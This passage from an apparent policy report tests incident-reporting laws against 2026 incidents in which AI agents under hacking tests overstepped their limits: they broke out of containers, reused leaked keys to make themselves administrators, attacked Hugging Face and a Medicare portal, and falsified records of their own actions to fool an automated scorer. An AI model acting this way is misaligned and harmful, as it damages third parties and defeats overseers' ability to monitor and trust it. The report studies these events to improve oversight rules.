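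The attack was only partly a seizure of the kind this report covers. The agents gained control of another company's computers, but those computers processed datasets. OpenAI lists thefts of credentials, data and source code, but not of frontier weights.

### Which rules would have covered it

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The categories for weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and the attack had caused neither. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that these did not trigger the law either.

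SB 53's deception category comes closest to covering the incident because it requires no injury. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The testing exclusion probably would not have applied, because in AGORA's copy of the statute it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. The requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet, because the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

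The result would have been the same under New York's law if it had been in force, because its categories for model weights and loss of control also require injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services from January 2027.

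The table below treats the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July as a separate incident from the attack and shows when a report on each would have been due if the text had applied.

| Text | Would the attack count? | Effect of the testing exclusion | Report due on the 5 July compromise | Report due on the attack, from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No; no death or injury | Probably none | 20 July | 4 August |
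| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (not yet in force) | No; no death or injury | Probably none | 8 July | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Probably, as loss of control | None; that category has no exclusion | 8 July | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Probably, if the Secretary had designated the model | Probably none | 12 July | 27 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Doubtful | Might remove it | 20 July | 4 August |
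| EU Code of Practice | Arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the research model | The AI Act exempts testing before release | 10 July | 25 July |

The AI Incident Reporting Act's exclusion applies only if the behaviour was caused solely by a test designed to elicit it. Agents had behaved similarly in May, during training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. One was completing a spreadsheet and another needed a missing file about proteins. When they could not get what they needed, they looked for ways around the network's limits. OpenAI would therefore have struggled to argue that ExploitGym alone caused the behaviour in July.

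The Kill Switch Act, as the U.S. Congress published it, excludes events during "structured testing", which may include ExploitGym. A training run is harder to describe as a test, so the bill might have covered the May breakouts but not the far more serious attack in July. The research model's unreleased status would not have excluded the whole July event from the bill, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and one of its agents also ran code on Hugging Face's systems.

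European law raises the same difficulty about release. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents depends on market access. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025), but these are of little use if the duty does not cover the main model.

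Other classifications set a much lower bar. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm of some kind. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry on the attack in the organisation's incident monitor, treats the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as enough harm to meet it, though the entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

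### When OpenAI knew enough

OpenAI published its findings one day after connecting its agents to the attack, so it could easily have met any deadline that started on 20 July. But the attack was already a week old by then, so a deadline could have helped Hugging Face only if it had started with one of the earlier warnings.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Under the FRONTIER Act's objective test, the strongest candidate for the start of the 72-hour period is the evening of 5 July, when responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that could run commands. The period would have ended at 19:50 UTC on 8 July, about 57 hours before the agents first extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July.

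An official who read the report immediately would have had time to ask why OpenAI had already resumed its hacking tests. She would not have known that Hugging Face was the target, and no bill would have required her to read the report that week. The 15-day deadlines in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI could also have argued that it did not know enough on 5 July. By its own account, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not seen the significance of the agents' message board, although a team had noticed the board in May and responders had found it again in June. A drafter should therefore specify whose knowledge counts. If the period starts only when senior staff understand an event, a company can have all the necessary facts spread across three teams without yet having to report anything.

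Hugging Face's experience supports leaving the taker's identity out of the first report. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion and states that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model had carried it out. Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A company without such a tool ready might have needed several days to collect the facts a report requires.

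The agents' motive was still disputed six weeks later. Some accounts described an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Under a definition based on the system's goal, like the Kill Switch Act's, officials would have had to choose between these explanations. A definition based on unauthorised access would have applied either way.

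### The takeover inside OpenAI

The closest match to a seizure of frontier compute happened inside OpenAI on 19 July (UTC). A different research model was being tested on ExploitGym when its agents found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used the keys to make themselves administrators again, then gained full administrator control of a cluster in the research environment.

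| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of their container and gain full control of the machine beneath it |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

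The cluster supplied isolated computers for training and testing. Controlling it did not necessarily mean controlling the chips that ran OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not describe the agents copying weights from it. The incident is therefore still a partial match, but it has the main features of a takeover: new administrators whom no authorised person had approved, and the power to change how the system ran. The outside investigators did not cover this event, so the only account is OpenAI's.

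The AI Incident Reporting Act's clause on models that seek unauthorised access fits this incident well. The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control category would probably cover it too. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing would again be an obstacle.

OpenAI began to respond five and a half hours after the alarm, before any reporting deadline in these texts would have expired. A shutdown order could hardly have come sooner, but it might have been more useful in the following days. OpenAI reported the research models' workloads shut down by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. It then found another saved version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI wanted to stop its own models and still needed more than a week to find every version in use. A company under an emergency order would have had to carry out the same search.

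It is uncertain whether a Secretary could have issued such an order under the FRONTIER Act. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a type of conduct the bill covers. But the Secretary would also have had to find an imminent risk of harm above the bill's catastrophic thresholds. The July attack caused no harm on that scale, so the Secretary would have needed evidence of what the models might do next.

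OpenAI has since adopted something close to a fast trigger of its own. Staff who receive a severe alarm are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI's staff received alarms in June and early July without recognising what was happening.

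### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June. It notified the Australian government on 10 September. The incident is useful here because of the long gaps between the access, OpenAI's awareness of it and the notice, although it is not a seizure, since a health portal is neither frontier weights nor frontier compute.

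The notice came 84 days after the access. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the access and 10 to 40 days before the notice, depending on the day. If a reporting rule had covered the event and started its deadline at awareness, the deadline would have run from that day in August.

| Deadline from awareness | Latest possible due date, if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Would a notice on 10 September have been in time? |
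|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 3 September | No |
| 5 days | 5 September | No |
| 7 days | 7 September | No |
| 15 days | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |

A 72-hour deadline would therefore have brought the notice forward by at least a week, and by 37 days if OpenAI had learned of the access on 1 August. But Australia would still have waited at least 47 days after the access for notice.

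OpenAI's monitoring also missed agents that took over a German wiki. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Officials should therefore be able to receive evidence from outsiders and pass it to the developer, because that would also start the developer's reporting period.

The Medicare case also exposes a gap in who receives the report. Under the US bills, the ordinary report goes to an American department, and the Australian government would have depended on that department to pass it on. A drafter could require the developer to notify the agency and the owner of the affected system at the same time. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

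### Leaked weights, from LLaMA onwards

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already saved and shared them.

The leaked weights were complete and working, but the model was not a frontier model in the legal sense. The largest version has 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the same leak today.

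A leak like LLaMA's would also be hard to detect with the alarms that suit Larkfield. Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers' own machines, so copies on devices it did not manage were normal. The leaker may have been authorised to hold the file but not to share it. A definition of exfiltration should therefore cover someone who exceeds the terms on which they received a copy, and the developer's reporting period should start when it learns of the leak. A report would have added little here, since any official could see the download link. A reporting duty is more useful when the thief keeps the copy private.

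A similar leak affected the French developer Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. The weights were closed, but the model was again far below the legal threshold. Because the leaked version was compressed, a rule that covered only exact copies of the original weights would have missed it.

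A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the FBI, and the intrusion became public only in July 2024. No clause covering model weights would have applied, because the hacker took none. S. 4656 might have covered the theft of sensitive information, but only if the hacker was a foreign adversary, and OpenAI believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

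No theft of closed frontier weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025, but that is weak evidence that none had happened. A developer may never notice that its weights have been copied, and for most of the time before then, no American law required a developer that did notice to tell anyone.

### Hijacked AI clusters

In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay. Since at least September 2023, intruders had taken over hundreds of clusters running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Many used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, and some could also have read passwords and AI models stored there.

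People took over AI compute in this incident, but none of the clusters is known to be a frontier cluster. The incident fits none of the frontier bills' incident categories unless an intruder also reached a frontier model's weights. Computer-crime law fits better, although an intruder might dispute that they lacked authority. Ray did not require a password by default, because its developers expected customers to run it inside a protected network. Van Buren's test of whether a gate is open or closed is awkward to apply to a system whose owner never installed one.

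The illustrative limit of 24,000 chip-hours would have caught a large or long hijacking. The campaign lasted about seven months, and an intruder controlling 100 chips would have reached the limit in ten days. An intruder with four chips would have needed 250 days, so the rule would have excluded most small clusters, as it should. But the limit works only if the owner notices the intruder, and many owners did not.

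### Where the severity table goes wrong

The table below shows the level each main event would have reached if the four-level scale had been in force. "None" means the event would have reached no level.

| Event | Match for seizure | Reporting result | Level on the scale | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Partial: another company's clusters, no frontier weights | Not covered by SB 53; probably covered by the FRONTIER and AI Incident Reporting Acts | 3 for Hugging Face, if it took part; none for OpenAI | A separate report from OpenAI |
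| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July 2026 | Partial, but the closest for compute | As above | 2 | 3 |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | None | 72-hour, 5-day and 7-day deadlines missed; 15 days uncertain | None | None; a rule on AI intrusions should cover it |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Partial: complete weights, far below the threshold | Not covered | None, because the weights would not be listed | None |
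| Ray clusters, 2023–2024 | Partial: real takeovers, no known frontier cluster | Not covered by the frontier bills | 3 | 1 or 2 for most |

The most serious error is that Level 3 applies only when an "outsider" uses the cluster. The agents were running on OpenAI's own cluster as part of a test its staff had approved, and they became a danger by exceeding that permission. Level 3 should instead apply to any person or AI system that controls the cluster beyond what the approvers allowed.

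The scale also misses the compromise of 5 July, because the unknown administrator appeared on Artifactory, not on the cluster. An attacker who controls a supporting server may be one step from the cluster, so level 2 should include any service that can change what the cluster runs. With that correction, OpenAI would have had to call within two hours of the alarm on 5 July, more than five days before Hugging Face lost any private information.

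The Ray hijackings, by contrast, would fall under too high a level, because Level 3 has no minimum size. The duty officer would have 15 minutes to report an intruder mining cryptocurrency on eight chips. A lower level would suit an intruder who has no frontier model and controls too few chips to reach the chip-hour limit within a month.

Level 4 depends partly on the agency's list of dangerous models. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype used by a few researchers, so a list compiled from commercial releases would not have included it. Developers would have to register such models when they first run them with software tools, rather than when they put them on sale.

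Finally, OpenAI would not assign the attack on Hugging Face any level on the scale, because nobody had taken OpenAI's weights or cluster. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems should have to report the break-in under a separate trigger for loss of control. Adding such break-ins to the seizure scale would make one duty officer classify two different kinds of event, and would bring in cases such as the Medicare portal that involve no frontier weights or compute.

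These corrections fit the five events partly because they are based on those events. The corrections also assume that staff recognise what an alarm means. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already traced the agents' activity to the test and decided that it could continue.
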